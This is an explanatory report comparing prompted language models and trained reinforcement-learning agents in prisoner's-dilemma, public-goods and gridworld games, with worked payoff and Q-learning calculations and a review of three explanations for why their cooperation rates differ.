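# Prompted language models and trained reinforcement-learning agents in the same social dilemmas

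## The games and the two kinds of agent

A social dilemma is a game in which each player gains by acting selfishly, yet all are worse off if everyone does. Researchers have used such games since the 1950s to study when people cooperate, and computer scientists now have two kinds of artificial agent play them. A prompted agent is a large language model, a neural network trained on a large amount of text to predict what comes next. It reads a description of the game and its history, then writes a move. Its weights (the numbers that determine how it responds) do not change as it plays. An agent trained from scratch is a reinforcement-learning program that starts with random weights, plays the game many thousands of times and learns only from the reward.

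Prompted language models and trained reinforcement-learning agents often behave differently when given the same payoffs. The cause is hard to identify because other parts of the game usually differ, even when the payoff table is identical.

### The prisoner's dilemma, once and repeated

The smallest social dilemma, the Prisoner's Dilemma, has two players with two moves each. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher discussed it at the RAND Corporation in 1950, and Albert Tucker supplied the name and the story, in which a prosecutor separately tempts two arrested robbers to confess. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* defines the game by four payoffs, with T > R > P > S: the temptation T for defecting while the other cooperates, the reward R for mutual cooperation, the punishment P for mutual defection, and the sucker's payoff S for cooperating alone. *Kant-Q* (Bharadwaj,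 Gujar and Narahari, 2026) trains learners with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, and *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues, 2025) gives language models the same payoffs. In the table, the row player's payoff comes first.

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Defect | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Defecting earns 5 instead of 3 if the other player cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if the other player defects. Defection therefore "strictly dominates" cooperation, meaning it is better whatever the other player does. Two players who both follow this reasoning get 1 each when they could have had 3 each. Mutual defection is also the only Nash equilibrium, an outcome from which neither player can gain by changing only their own move. Because R (3) is larger than the average of T and S (2.5), a pair cannot beat steady cooperation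 by taking turns exploiting each other.

In the iterated prisoner's dilemma, the same two players play the game repeatedly. Future payoffs are weighted by a discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, so a payoff k rounds away is multiplied by γ^k. One can also read γ as the probability that another round follows. A player who earns 3 in every round then has a total of 3 + 3γ + 3γ² + … = 3/(1 − γ).

Now put that player against tit-for-tat, the strategy that cooperates in the first round and afterwards copies whatever the other player did last. Tit-for-tat looks back exactly one round, so only the player's own last move affects what comes next, and only three courses of play need comparing:

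- Cooperating forever earns 3/(1 − γ).
- Defecting forever earns 5 once and 1 ever after, or 5 + γ/(1 − γ).
- Alternating between defection and cooperation earns 5, 0, 5, 0 and so on, or 5/(1 − γ²).

Cooperating does at least as well as defecting forever when 3 ≥ 5(1 − γ) + γ, which means γ ≥ 1/2. It does at least as well as alternating only when 3(1 + γ) ≥ 5, which means γ ≥ 2/3, the stricter condition. Both studies set γ to 0.9, so over an endless game cooperating earns a total of 30, defecting forever earns 14, and alternating earns about 26.

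The threshold depends on the sizes of the payoffs as well as their order. *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues, 2021) uses payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0 for the prisoner's dilemma in its test suite. By the same algebra, cooperating with a tit-for-tat player then yields at least as much as defecting when γ is 1/3 or higher. Cooperation therefore requires much more patience in one of these two prisoner's dilemmas than in the other.

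The condition also applies only when the partner already plays tit-for-tat. If the partner always defects, defecting is the best reply at any γ. So above the threshold the repeated game has both a cooperative and a defecting equilibrium, and the payoffs alone do not determine which one a pair of agents will reach. Whether learners ever reach the cooperative one is an experimental question. In theory, a known last round makes cooperation harder to sustain. A selfish player defects in the last round because nothing follows it. Cooperating in the round before then earns nothing later, so the player defects there too, and the same reasoning applies back to the first round. This may matter less in practice, since Piche and colleagues trained language models on ten-round games and report no empirical difference between fixed and random game lengths.

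### Public goods and shared stocks

With more than two players the usual test is the linear public-goods game. Each of N players starts with an endowment e and puts some part of it, c, into a common pot. The experimenter multiplies the pot by m and divides it equally among everyone, whether they paid in or not. Player i ends with

payoff of i = e − cᵢ + (m/N) × (c₁ + c₂ + … + c_N)

This is a dilemma whenever m lies between 1 and N. With four players, 10 coins each and m = 2, every coin put in the pot returns half a coin to each player, so the giver loses half a coin and the group gains one. Each player ends with 20 coins if all four give everything, and with 10 if nobody gives. If three give everything and the fourth gives nothing, the pot of 30 doubles to 60 and pays 15 to each player, which leaves the givers with 15 and the fourth player with 25. The fourth player is free-riding, which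 means taking the benefit of a shared good without contributing to it. A lone giver does worst, ending with 5 while the others have 15.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a threshold version of the public goods game, in which everyone receives a benefit if enough people contribute at a fixed cost, and nobody receives anything otherwise. If the group needs exactly one more contribution to reach the threshold, and the benefit is worth more than the cost, even a purely selfish player does better by contributing. This never happens in the linear game, so a contribution there is much better evidence of something other than self-interest.

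A renewable shared resource adds a stock that the players' own choices change. Let S be the stock, H the total harvest, r the growth rate and K the capacity. Then a simple general form is

next stock = min(K, (1 + r) × (S − H))

GovSim, a simulated fishery for testing language models, belongs to this family. Suppose a full lake holds 100 tons and r = 1, so whatever the players leave behind doubles by the next season. If they catch 50 tons, the remaining 50 grow back to 100, and they can repeat this indefinitely. If they catch 60, the remaining 40 grow back to only 80, and if they catch everything, the lake stays empty.

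Taking an extra ton today is tempting because the taker keeps all of it, while everyone shares the loss of two tons next season. If five players split the catch evenly, the taker's part of that first loss is 0.4 tons. Later seasons add to the loss, so a patient enough player may still hold back. Greed hurts the taker even if nobody reacts, because there is less to catch in the next round, whereas in the repeated prisoner's dilemma it hurts a player only if the other retaliates.

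### Three gridworlds

Gridworlds set these social dilemmas on a two-dimensional grid, where an agent has to walk, turn and aim as well as decide whom to help. A typical episode lasts 1,000 steps.

In Gathering, agents collect apples worth one point each. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Gallego, 2026) uses a version in which apples reappear every 25 steps and two hits from a tagging beam remove a rival for 25 steps. Shooting removes competition for the apples, but it takes time, and a group that fights a lot harvests less.

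Cleanup is a public-goods game with a river and an orchard. Apples grow more slowly as waste builds up in the river, and they stop growing past a certain level of pollution. Someone has to leave the orchard to clean the river while the others keep picking. In Gallego's version, agents lose one point each time they use the cleaning beam, and they can fire a penalty beam that takes 50 points from its target. In the seven-player version by Leibo and colleagues, the cleaner loses picking time rather than points, and a hit from the penalty beam removes the target for 50 steps.

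Commons Harvest is a spatial version of the renewable stock, with sixteen players in its open version. The probability that a picked apple regrows on each step depends on how many apples remain close by: 0.025 with three or more, 0.005 with two, 0.001 with one and zero with none, so a completely stripped patch never regrows. A player alone on the map would have no reason to take a patch's last apple until the episode was nearly over, but with fifteen others around, somebody else may eat the apple if the player leaves it.

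### One decision by each agent

A Q-learning agent keeps a table with one number for each combination of situation and action. The number estimates the total discounted reward from taking that action in that situation and choosing well afterwards. In the iterated prisoner's dilemma of Bharadwaj and colleagues, the situation, or state, is what both players did in the previous round, so the table has eight entries, one for each of two actions in each of four states. The agent does not have the game's payoff table, and each entry in its own table starts as a random number between 0 and 1.

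Each round it looks up the two entries for the current state. In half the rounds it picks a move at random, to keep trying things out, and otherwise it takes the move with the higher entry. It then receives a reward r, observes the new state s′, and corrects the one entry that it used:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α × [r + γ × max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

Here s is the old state, a is the action taken, and α is the learning rate. The maximum is over the actions a′ available in the new state. The term in brackets is the difference between the action's value as estimated from this round and its previous value in the table.

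Some made-up numbers show one step. Both players cooperated last round, and for that state the table holds 0.4 for cooperating and 0.7 for defecting. The agent defects, the other player cooperates, and the reward is 5. Suppose the better of the two entries for the new state is 0.6. With γ at 0.9 and α at 0.1, the round suggests a value of 5 + 0.54 = 5.54, and the entry for defecting rises from 0.7 to 0.7 + 0.1 × 4.84 = 1.184. The other seven entries stay put. Defection led cooperation by 0.3 in this state and now leads by 0.784, so the agent is further from switching than it was a moment ago. Bharadwaj and colleagues let α shrink with use, from 1 at an entry's first update to about 0.04 at its hundredth, and run the whole procedure for 300,000 rounds. (Their own algorithm, Kant-Q, updates only after rounds in which all agents chose the same action. Plain Q-learning has no such condition.)

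The update contains no term for the other player, whose move affects the table only through the reward and the new state. Such an agent is called an independent learner because it maximises its own reward and treats everyone else as part of the environment. This works well when the environment has fixed odds, as a slot machine does. It is less reliable when the other player is also learning, because a table entry that was accurate a thousand rounds ago may be out of date if the opponent now plays differently.

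No table would be large enough for a gridworld, so the agents of Leibo and colleagues use a neural network instead. They receive a colour image of 88 by 88 pixels at every step and train for a billion steps. The mechanism is more complex, but reward still changes the numbers that determine the next action.

A prompted agent chooses its moves from a written prompt, and reward does not train it. A small program around the language model assembles a text with the rules, the goal, the moves so far and the required form of the answer. For a game of dividing hats, books and balls, the prompt used by Piche and colleagues includes the player's name, how proposals turn into points, the goal of maximising total points over the whole game, and the exact wording required for the reply. The model splits the text into tokens (words and pieces of words) and computes a probability for every possible next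 token. The program draws one, adds it to the text and repeats until it has a full answer, then extracts the move.

Suppose, again with made-up numbers, that the move labels are A for cooperating and B for defecting, and that after a round of mutual cooperation the model gives A a probability of 0.8 and B a probability of 0.2. The move drawn is B. The other player chose A, so the payoff is 5, the same as the Q-learner's. The program adds a line to the history and sends the longer text back to the model for the next round. The model's weights stay the same, but the 5 is now part of its input. It affects the next move only to the extent that earlier training made the model respond differently to such text. A change in the model's moves that comes about this way is called in-context adaptation. The model's prior is its tendency to choose A before it has seen any outcome of the current game.

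A prompted agent returns to its starting state if its history is deleted, whereas a trained Q-learner keeps its table of learned values even if the last round is hidden from it. But a sentence in the prompt can produce behavior that a learner needs many rounds to learn. Piche and colleagues told a model with no training on the game to play A first and then copy the other player, and it roughly did so in the prisoner's dilemma.

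### What has to match

Two agents face an identical dilemma only if all of the following agree, and published comparisons tend to miss on several.

- Payoffs. The numbers must be the same, and so must the objective. Gallego compares policies written by language models with a Q-learner that received cooperative reward shaping, meaning extra reward for cooperative behaviour, so that learner was not playing for the game's own reward.
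- Horizon. This covers the number of rounds, the discount and whether the agent can tell that the end is near. A Q-learner has γ built into its update. A prompted model has no discount factor unless the text supplies one, and even then nothing guarantees that its answers reflect it.
- Observations. A table indexed by the last round cannot hold a strategy such as "forgive one defection but not two in a row", while a model with the full transcript can follow it. In Gallego's experiments the code that the models write reads the entire state of the grid, and the Q-learner gets a set of hand-crafted features.
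- Actions. Gallego's language models never steer an agent step by step. They write a Python program, with ready-made route-finding at its disposal, and the program plays. An agent that has to choose every turn and step for itself has a harder job.
- Communication. In one of the games of Piche and colleagues each player sends the other a free-form message before they divide some coins. A table of eight numbers has nowhere to put a message.
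- Opponents. An agent may face copies of itself, a fixed strategy such as tit-for-tat, or another learner that changes as it plays. Cooperation with a copy is weak evidence about cooperation with a stranger.
- Experience. The Q-learner arrives with none and then plays 300,000 rounds. The language model may have played no rounds at all, but it has probably read a great deal about the prisoner's dilemma. For that reason Piche and colleagues removed the game's name and relabelled the moves A and B, though a model could perhaps still recognise the game from its payoffs.

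Experimenters can vary and report how much experience the two kinds of agent have, but they cannot equalise it completely, because a language model must be trained on text before it can use a prompt.

Even stating the rules gives a prompted model information that the trained agents lack. Leibo and colleagues withhold the rules of their games from the agents, who have to discover them by exploring; game theorists call this a game of incomplete information. The learners of Bharadwaj and colleagues do not know their game either, and the paper points out that if they did, they could compute the solution directly. To see why defecting is better in a single round, a player needs to know only their own payoffs, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes. A prompted model has those before its first move. A Q-learner cannot compare 5 with 3 until it has received both, and it receives 3 only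 when both players cooperate in the same round, which happens one time in four if both choose at random. To learn that cooperation earns more against tit-for-tat, it must also experience retaliation often enough for the later losses to lower its value estimates for the defections that caused them.

In the prisoner's dilemma, the learner's early ignorance of the payoffs probably matters little by the end of training. Half of all moves are random, so each of the four joint outcomes has at least a one in sixteen chance in every round, or at least 18,750 expected occurrences over 300,000 rounds. Early ignorance matters more in Cleanup, where a learner has to work out from pixels that the apples stopped growing because of a dirty river elsewhere on the map. A prompt can explain this to a language model in one sentence.

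An experimenter could make the two problems more alike by hiding the rules from the language model and showing it only past moves and rewards, although the model would still have what it learned from its training text. Giving the rules to the reinforcement-learning agent works less well, because it can then solve the game by calculation and is no longer an agent trained from scratch.

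## Three explanations of why the agents behave differently

Researchers who compare the two kinds of agent explain the differences in roughly three ways. The inheritance explanation is that a language model picks up social norms from human text and later training, so it starts out cooperative, while an agent trained from scratch has no reason to. The optimisation explanation is that the agents differ because nobody has trained the prompted model on this game's reward, and that its cooperation fades once it receives such training or reasons harder about its own payoff. The interface explanation is that much of the measured gap comes from prompt wording, answer formats and skill at moving around, and has little to do with willingness to cooperate.

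This report separates the three explanations to make them easier to compare, but the authors do not divide them this way. Several authors hold two of these views at once, which is reasonable, since all three could be partly true.

### Norms inherited from text and post-training

A Q-learner whose table starts with random numbers cooperates about half the time at first, by chance, and after that only reward changes its behaviour. Piche and colleagues contrast such "tabula-rasa agents" with language models, which come with "rich priors and human-like social norms". They attribute those norms to post-training. A language model first learns to predict text, in a stage called pretraining, and a model that has had only this stage is called a base model. In post-training, developers typically fine-tune the model on example answers and then optimise it further towards answers that people prefer.

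*Traces of Social Competence in Large Language Models* (2026) suggests a possible mechanism by which post-training could affect play in a matrix game. Post-training rewards helpful responses and penalises failures to coordinate with the user's intent, and a habit of accommodating the user might carry over to the other player. Applying this to the prisoner's dilemma is conjecture, because the paper tested whether models can keep track of another person's false beliefs, and even on that its results were mixed.

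Willis, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate*, make a similar conjecture. They asked models to write strategies for the repeated game, and the strategies meant to be neutral performed much like the ones meant to be cooperative. They suspect that fine-tuning towards human values produced the bias, but they say the models may simply have trouble telling the two instructions apart.

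The broadest case comes from *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026), which tested 25 models from seven developers in 38 games, with arbitrary letters as action labels. The models performed alike in coordination and competition, but their cooperation rates differed widely. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 71.5 per cent of the time and GPT-5 Nano 1.5 per cent. A model's developer predicted its cooperation rate better than its size did. Affonso infers that strategic skill comes from pretraining text, which developers largely share, and that cooperativeness comes from alignment procedures, which differ between them.

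That range overstates the difference somewhat, because the models faced different opponents. Nine frontier models, including Opus 4.6, played only against fixed strategies such as tit-for-tat, while the smaller models also played each other. Among the frontier models, GPT-5.4 cooperated 48.4 per cent of the time, so the gap is smaller but remains. Affonso also concedes that observational data cannot identify the cause.

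The last round provides better evidence. The prompt told the models that the game had ten rounds, but two Claude Opus models still cooperated 56 to 57 per cent of the time in the tenth, when self-interest gave them no reason to. An inherited norm would explain this, and so would a tendency to keep doing what they had been doing.

Supporters of the inheritance explanation disagree about which stage of training is responsible. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos (2026), in *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models*, examined the internal computations of Llama-3-8B and found a stronger pull towards cooperation in the base model than in its instruction-tuned version. They suggest that the model absorbed this pull from human writing, "whose tone is predominantly cooperative", but call this an interpretation, not a result. Their evidence also comes from only one small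 model choosing between the words "Cooperate" and "Defect".

*Coopshift* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2026) compared successive training stages in seven model families. When the models could see forty past rounds, the post-trained versions cooperated less on average than their base models in all six games with a cooperative and an uncooperative action. This is evidence against the view that language models cooperate because of post-training, at least for models of this size (about 2 to 8 billion weights).

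Pretraining may not supply the norm, however. In the *Coopshift* version of the prisoner's dilemma, the base models cooperated 53 to 54 per cent of the time, close to the rate expected from random choice, whether the benefit to others was large or barely covered the cost. A base model that hardly responds to the payoffs may have no norm at all.

Models also do not all inherit the same norms. *How large language models judge and influence human cooperation* (2025) found that the norms models apply when judging other people's actions can vary drastically within one family, such as Llama or Claude. That fits poorly with Affonso's clustering by developer, although judging someone else's move is a different task from choosing one's own.

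### Cooperation that optimisation removes

A prompted model may cooperate only because the game has never changed its weights. Suppose the other player cooperates with probability p, and take the payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0 from before. In a single round

- cooperating earns 3p on average;
- defecting earns 5p + (1 − p) = 4p + 1.

Defecting earns 1 + p more than cooperating, where p is the probability that the other player cooperates. This advantage grows from 1 against a certain defector to 2 against a certain cooperator. Reward training makes higher-reward actions more likely, so if two copies of a cooperative model train against each other, the immediate incentive to defect is largest at the start. A cooperative prior offers no protection against learning to defect unless defecting loses more reward in later rounds than it gains now.

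On this view, a language model and an agent trained from scratch differ mainly in how much training on the game they have had, and the same training would lead both to the same behaviour. Piche and colleagues argue that reinforcement learning "can strip away cooperative behaviour" from language models. They add that this can happen without anyone intending it, and that it is enough for each agent's owner to train it on its own objective.

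In older work, independent learners tend to end up defecting in single-round dilemmas because defection is the dominant action. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) connects this to reports that language models with stronger reasoning cooperate less. One such report, *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025), studies public-goods games and concludes that cooperation "is not a natural byproduct of increased model capability".

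Reward training and reasoning at length before a move could both make the choice depend more on the player's own payoff. Reward training changes the weights, whereas reasoning changes only the text the model conditions on. A reasoning model can work out in one line of text what a Q-learner has to learn over many rounds.

All six recent models in *CoopEval* defected throughout the single-round games, whether or not they were reasoning models. So a model can defect without training on that game and without long reasoning. The optimisation explanation could still hold if these models had already had a great deal of reward training on other tasks and a habit of maximising carried over. That is plausible, but *CoopEval* cannot test it because it compares finished models.

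Optimisation can also lead to cooperation. Tewolde and colleagues also let the models play repeatedly, see each other's records, delegate to a mediator or sign contracts. Under these arrangements, cooperation became more common when the researchers simulated selection for higher individual payoffs. The models' stated reasons for their choices were mostly self-interested. The best version of the optimisation explanation is therefore that training and reasoning push an agent towards whatever the incentives favour, which is defection in a single prisoner's dilemma but may not be in a repeated one.

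### Wording, interface and skill at moving

Renaming the actions doesn't affect a Q-learner, but it can affect a prompted model because the names are part of its input. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos had three large models answer with one word per round. All three cooperated every time, even though the prompt told them to maximise their own payoff and stated that mutual defection was the equilibrium. Removing the game's name didn't change this, but replacing "Cooperate" and "Defect" with "Circle" and "Square" reduced cooperation to roughly a third to a half of the time.

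If two words matter that much, comparing the 100 per cent figure with a Q-learner's cooperation rate shows very little about how each agent responds to the payoffs. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos end up combining the inheritance and interface explanations, arguing that the tendency comes from human text and that particular words trigger it.

*Agentic Large Language Models, a survey* (2025) describes a similar distinction by Lorè and Heydari, who separate reasoning about a game's structure from responsiveness to its framing, such as whether the other player is a casual friend or a diplomatic counterpart. A learner that sees only states and rewards doesn't receive this framing, so it can't respond to it.

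The interface can also cause mistakes. Willis and colleagues cite earlier findings that language models asked for one move at a time can fail to notice that an opponent is copying them. A player who doesn't realise it faces tit-for-tat will misjudge the consequences of defecting, whatever its norms. *Evolution of Cooperation in LLM-Agent Societies* (2025) raises the concern that weak arithmetic may keep models from properly understanding the payoffs. This is probably less of a problem for the latest models. Piche and colleagues, who argue for both of the other explanations, acknowledge that behaviour can depend on the required answer format.

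In a gridworld, a model that chooses to clean the river but cannot navigate there will have a score that looks like a free-rider's. Cross, Xiang and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothetical Minds*, avoid this by giving the language model a text version of the map and a hand-written planner that finds the path. They attribute the weakness of reinforcement-learning agents to a failure to adapt to unfamiliar partners during play. That may well be right, but the planner also spares the language model from finding its own path, which the trained agents had to learn to do from reward, so interface effects can favour either side.

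There is evidence that wording doesn't fully explain the agents' behavior. *The Emergence of Altruism in Large-Language-Model Agents Society* (2025) found that its models split into a selfish and an altruistic type, and that the split persisted across every variation of the prompt. The paper calls these tendencies "intrinsic model properties rather than artifacts of strategic nudging". Affonso's most cooperative models also cooperated when the choices were labeled with meaningless letters. Still, a result that holds across one team's prompts may not hold for wordings the team didn't try.

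### What each explanation predicts

Four changes to an experiment should help to tell the explanations apart. The table lists what each explanation implies if it accounts for most of the gap. The authors did not state their predictions in this form.

| Change | Inheritance | Optimisation | Interface |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hide the game's name and action labels | Little change, because the norm concerns the situation and not the words | Little change, because new labels add no training | Large shifts in either direction, for the prompted model only |
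| Train the model on the game's reward | It starts more cooperative than a blank learner and keeps part of that lead | It ends where an independent learner ends, which in a single-round dilemma is defection | Invalid moves and misread payoffs become rarer, and most of the gap goes with them |
| Let the model reason at length | Cooperation holds, even in a known last round | Cooperation falls where defecting pays and holds where retaliation makes it costly | Different wordings of the same game give more similar results |
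| Let a planner handle movement | The model cooperates about as often as it does in games without movement | Scores rise, but the choice between own reward and group reward stays the same | Much of the gap in scores disappears |

Hiding the game's name is a limited test of why a model cooperates. When Willis and colleagues presented the prisoner's dilemma as, for example, a trade negotiation, the models still seemed to recognise the structure and produced textbook strategies. Cooperation that persists after such a change could therefore come from a general norm or from a memorised answer. A drop in cooperation is also ambiguous, because the model could have inherited a norm tied to the word "cooperate". Testing several neutral wordings of the same payoffs would be more informative than testing one. Cooperation rates should be similar across the wordings if they reflect a norm about the situation,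 but scattered if they are an artefact.

Training on the reward is a cleaner test if the prompt stays fixed, because a change of wording then can't explain a fall in cooperation. Researchers need to count invalid answers separately, since a model that only learns the answer format will also get more reward.

Comparing short and long answers from the same weights helps isolate the effect of reasoning, because a reasoning model and an ordinary one also differ in their training. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos made this comparison and found that step-by-step reasoning moved their three large models towards mutual defection on average. This made the models do worse by the goal in their own prompt, because the game lasted fifty rounds and players earn 1 each per round if both always defect, compared with 3 each if both steadily cooperate. Less cooperation after longer reasoning is therefore not enough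 to show that a model has become better at pursuing its payoff, so it does not by itself support the optimisation explanation.

The planner test is fair only if both agents get the planner. If only the language model has one, a higher score could come from better route-finding, so the comparison would not show which agent is more willing to clean the river.

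## Whether agents trained from scratch must defect

The optimisation explanation relies on the idea that reward training by itself leads to defection. This is nearly true for a single round. In the repeated game, learners defect under some settings and cooperate under others. Several of the settings that affect the outcome are choices about the learning algorithm, such as how often it tries a random move.

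### The evidence for defection

The usual reference for the claim is *Multiagent reinforcement learning in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Sandholm and Crites, 1996), which tested Q-learners against tit-for-tat and against each other. Every learner found the optimal reply to tit-for-tat. Playing against another learner was harder, and the agents that did best at this had lookup tables, longer histories and longer exploration schedules.

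Duque, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024), in *Advantage Alignment Algorithms*, credit Sandholm and Crites with first showing that two Q-learners converge to mutual defection, and say Foerster and colleagues showed the same in 2018 for policy-gradient methods, which adjust the probabilities of actions directly. Sandholm and Crites' summary is milder. They report that all their learners had difficulty with each other, but that some designs coped better than others. Bertrand, Duque and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Play Q-learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, cite several earlier reports of cooperation, including the 2017 study by Leibo and others that used the Gathering game.

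In a recent 300,000-round run by Bharadwaj and colleagues, each player moved at random in half of all rounds. Independent Q-learners learned to defect in every state and earned 1 per round. The same algorithm learned to cooperate in every state when each agent received the pair's average payoff as its reward. That average is 3 if both cooperate, 2.5 if one does and 1 if neither does, so cooperating earns an agent more whatever the other player does.

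This comparison shows that the reward matters. It is weaker evidence about whether selfish learners must defect, because other settings in the run also made cooperation hard to reach.

### Why learners settle on defection

At the start of such a run both tables are random, so neither player retaliates systematically. If the partner cooperates half the time regardless of the previous round, defecting earns 1.5 more per round and does not reduce later rewards. The values for defection therefore become higher than those for cooperation in all four states. The partner is learning the same thing, and once it mostly defects, a learner that tries cooperating usually gets 0 instead of the 1 it would get by defecting. Neither agent meets a partner who is playing a cooperative equilibrium, even if one exists.

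Sandholm and Crites already attributed their learners' trouble to this moving target. Bertrand and colleagues describe the problem more precisely. When both players move entirely at random, the learning rule has only one fixed point (a table that further updates leave unchanged on average), and its policy is always to defect.

A learner could still discover cooperation by playing with a partner that retaliates reliably, but a partner that is also exploring retaliates less reliably. Suppose the partner plays tit-for-tat but picks a random move with probability 0.1. Half of those random moves match tit-for-tat, so the partner cooperates with probability 0.95 after the learner cooperates and 0.05 after it defects.

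- Always cooperating earns 3 × 0.95 = 2.85 per round, or 28.5 in total with γ at 0.9.
- Alternating earns 5 × 0.95 + 1 × 0.05 = 4.8 in the rounds of defection and 3 × 0.05 = 0.15 in the others. The total is (4.8 + 0.9 × 0.15)/(1 − 0.81), or 26.0.

If the probability of a random move rises to 0.5, as in the run by Bharadwaj and colleagues, the partner cooperates with probability 0.75 after cooperation and 0.25 after defection. Always cooperating is then worth 2.25 per round, for a discounted total of 22.5, while alternating is worth a total of (4 + 0.9 × 0.75)/0.19, or 24.6.

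| Partner's chance of a random move | Always cooperate | Alternate | Always defect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30.0 | 26.3 | 14.0 |
| 0.1 | 28.5 | 26.0 | 15.6 |
| 0.5 | 22.5 | 24.6 | 22.0 |

Alternating becomes a better reply than full cooperation once the chance of a random move passes about 0.32. The example explains why full cooperation stops being the best reply, but not why the learners defected all the time. Always defecting is still the worst of the three replies when the chance of a random move is 0.5, and the partner in the example never learns.

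Two learners would not keep playing tit-for-tat in any case, because it is not an equilibrium for both to play it. *Learning to cooperate in a changing world* (Geng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) analyses Q-learners in a repeated donation game, where a player who cooperates loses c and the other player gains b. Against tit-for-tat, a patient learner does better to always cooperate than to copy its partner, because answering a defection with another defection prolongs the retaliation. An impatient learner does better to always defect.

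Bertrand and colleagues list only three fixed-point strategies for learners that share a table, remember one round and rarely explore. One is to always defect. Grim trigger cooperates after mutual cooperation and defects otherwise, so one defection ends cooperation for good. Pavlov, or win-stay, lose-shift, cooperates whenever both players made the same move in the last round. After a lone defection, two Pavlov players both defect for one round and then return to cooperating.

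Because that punishment lasts only one round, Pavlov needs a fairly small temptation. A defector gains T − R now and loses R − P in the next round, so Pavlov is stable only if

γ > (T − R)/(R − P)

With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the right-hand side is 2/2 = 1, so no discount factor below 1 is large enough. Pavlov therefore could not be an equilibrium for the learners that Bharadwaj and colleagues studied.

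The exploration rate ruled out grim trigger. Once a partner that moves at random in half of all rounds starts punishing, it cooperates by accident a quarter of the time, so a learner that defects earns 2 per round, for a discounted total of 20. Before the punishment starts, the value of continuing to cooperate is x = 2.25 + 0.9 × (0.75x + 0.25 × 20), which gives 20.8. Defecting at once is worth 4 + 0.9 × 20 = 22. The learner gains by defecting first because an accidental defection will soon end the cooperation anyway. With random moves in a tenth of rounds, the same calculation gives 23.4 for cooperating and 15.6 for defecting, so grim trigger can sustain cooperation.

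Always defecting was the only one of the three strategies left in that run. The result is correct, but it follows largely from the payoffs and a constant, high exploration rate.

### Q-learners that cooperate

Bertrand and colleagues prove that Q-learners can start out defecting and end up cooperating. The proof requires optimistic starting values, meaning that the initial Q-table has values that are too high for some actions. Under these conditions and without exploration, learning goes through three phases.

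1. Both agents defect. Each round lowers the value of defecting after mutual defection towards its true level, P/(1 − γ). The value of cooperating there started above that level and nothing has tested it, so at some point it becomes the higher of the two and both agents cooperate.
2. The agents still defect after mutual cooperation, so they alternate between cooperating together and defecting together. The value of defecting after mutual cooperation falls until it drops below the value of cooperating.
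3. Both agents now play Pavlov. The starting value for cooperating was set below what cooperation really earns, so further rounds raise it and the policy stays put.

Both agents change strategy in the same round because they share a single table. This is self-play in a strict sense, and Bertrand and colleagues call it the main limitation of their analysis. Agents with separate tables could easily switch at different times, and the first to cooperate would be exploited. However, they point to simulations in *Intrinsic fluctuations of reinforcement learning promote cooperation* (Barfuss and Meylahn, 2023), where separate learners still cooperate most of the time.

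The version of the theorem that allows exploration is weaker, showing only that with high probability the agents reach either Pavlov or the alternating strategy of the second phase, in which they cooperate only half the time. It also requires small learning steps and rare exploration. In simulations with a discount factor of 0.6, cooperation disappeared when each agent took its lower-valued action with probability 0.2. In the run by Bharadwaj and colleagues, agents moved at random in half of all rounds, which amounts to taking the lower-valued action with probability 0.25.

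Starting values differed as well. In the game with payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0, the first phase requires the starting value for cooperating after mutual defection to be above 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. Bharadwaj and colleagues drew their starting values between 0 and 1, well below this threshold.

Geng and colleagues prove, without assuming a shared table, that a strategy is stable under Q-learning if each of its moves is strictly the best reply in its situation. For the donation game, this makes grim trigger stable when γ > c/b and Pavlov stable when γ > c/(b − c), though grim trigger breaks down when a high discount factor is combined with low exploration. In their simulations, agents that began by defecting learned Pavlov. Always defecting was also stable in these simulations, but each update used a finite sample of play, and chance variation in the samples pushed the agents out of it. *Emergence of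 Cooperation in Two-agent Repeated Games with Reinforcement Learning* (2023) also reports pairs of Q-learners that sustained cooperation by playing like Pavlov when they had strong memory and gave enough weight to future rewards.

The best data on how often this happens with ordinary settings come from economists. Kasberger, Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Cooperation*, trained pairs of Q-learners with separate tables and exploration that faded out over time. Each agent received 50 for defecting against a cooperator, 12 for cooperating against a defector, 25 for mutual defection, and 32, 40 or 48 for mutual cooperation. They ran 1,000 pairs for each combination of mutual-cooperation payoff and discount factor, using four discount factors from 0.5 to 0.95. Training stopped once neither policy had changed for 100 million rounds, or after a billion rounds, and the pair then played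 1,000 rounds without learning.

The algorithms' cooperation mostly rose with the reward and the discount factor. It was almost absent at the low end and never exceeded 60 per cent at the baseline settings. People who played the same games in the laboratory cooperated more in all twelve combinations of reward and discount factor, and the difference was significant in eight. The gap was widest with a reward of 40 and a discount factor of 0.75, where people cooperated about 60 per cent of the time and the algorithms 0.35 per cent.

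More exploration during training raised cooperation in some settings and lowered it in others. Kasberger and colleagues raised the expected number of random trials per table entry from 20 to 1,000. At a discount factor of 0.95, their figures imply that cooperation rose by about 30 percentage points when the reward was 40 or 48 and fell by about 30 when it was 32. The condition for Pavlov may explain part of this difference. It requires a discount factor above 18/7 when the reward is 32, which is impossible, but only above 0.67 when the reward is 40 and 0.09 when it is 48. The condition can't explain all of it, because at a reward of 40 and a discount factor of 0.9, extra exploration reduced cooperation by about 20 points even though Pavlov was possible.

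These learners started with values well below what mutual defection earns, so optimistic starting values help agents learn to cooperate but aren't necessary. Some pairs even settled on tit-for-tat, which should not be stable. It probably survived because exploration had stopped, and two tit-for-tat players who make no mistakes never learn that retaliating lowers their payoff.

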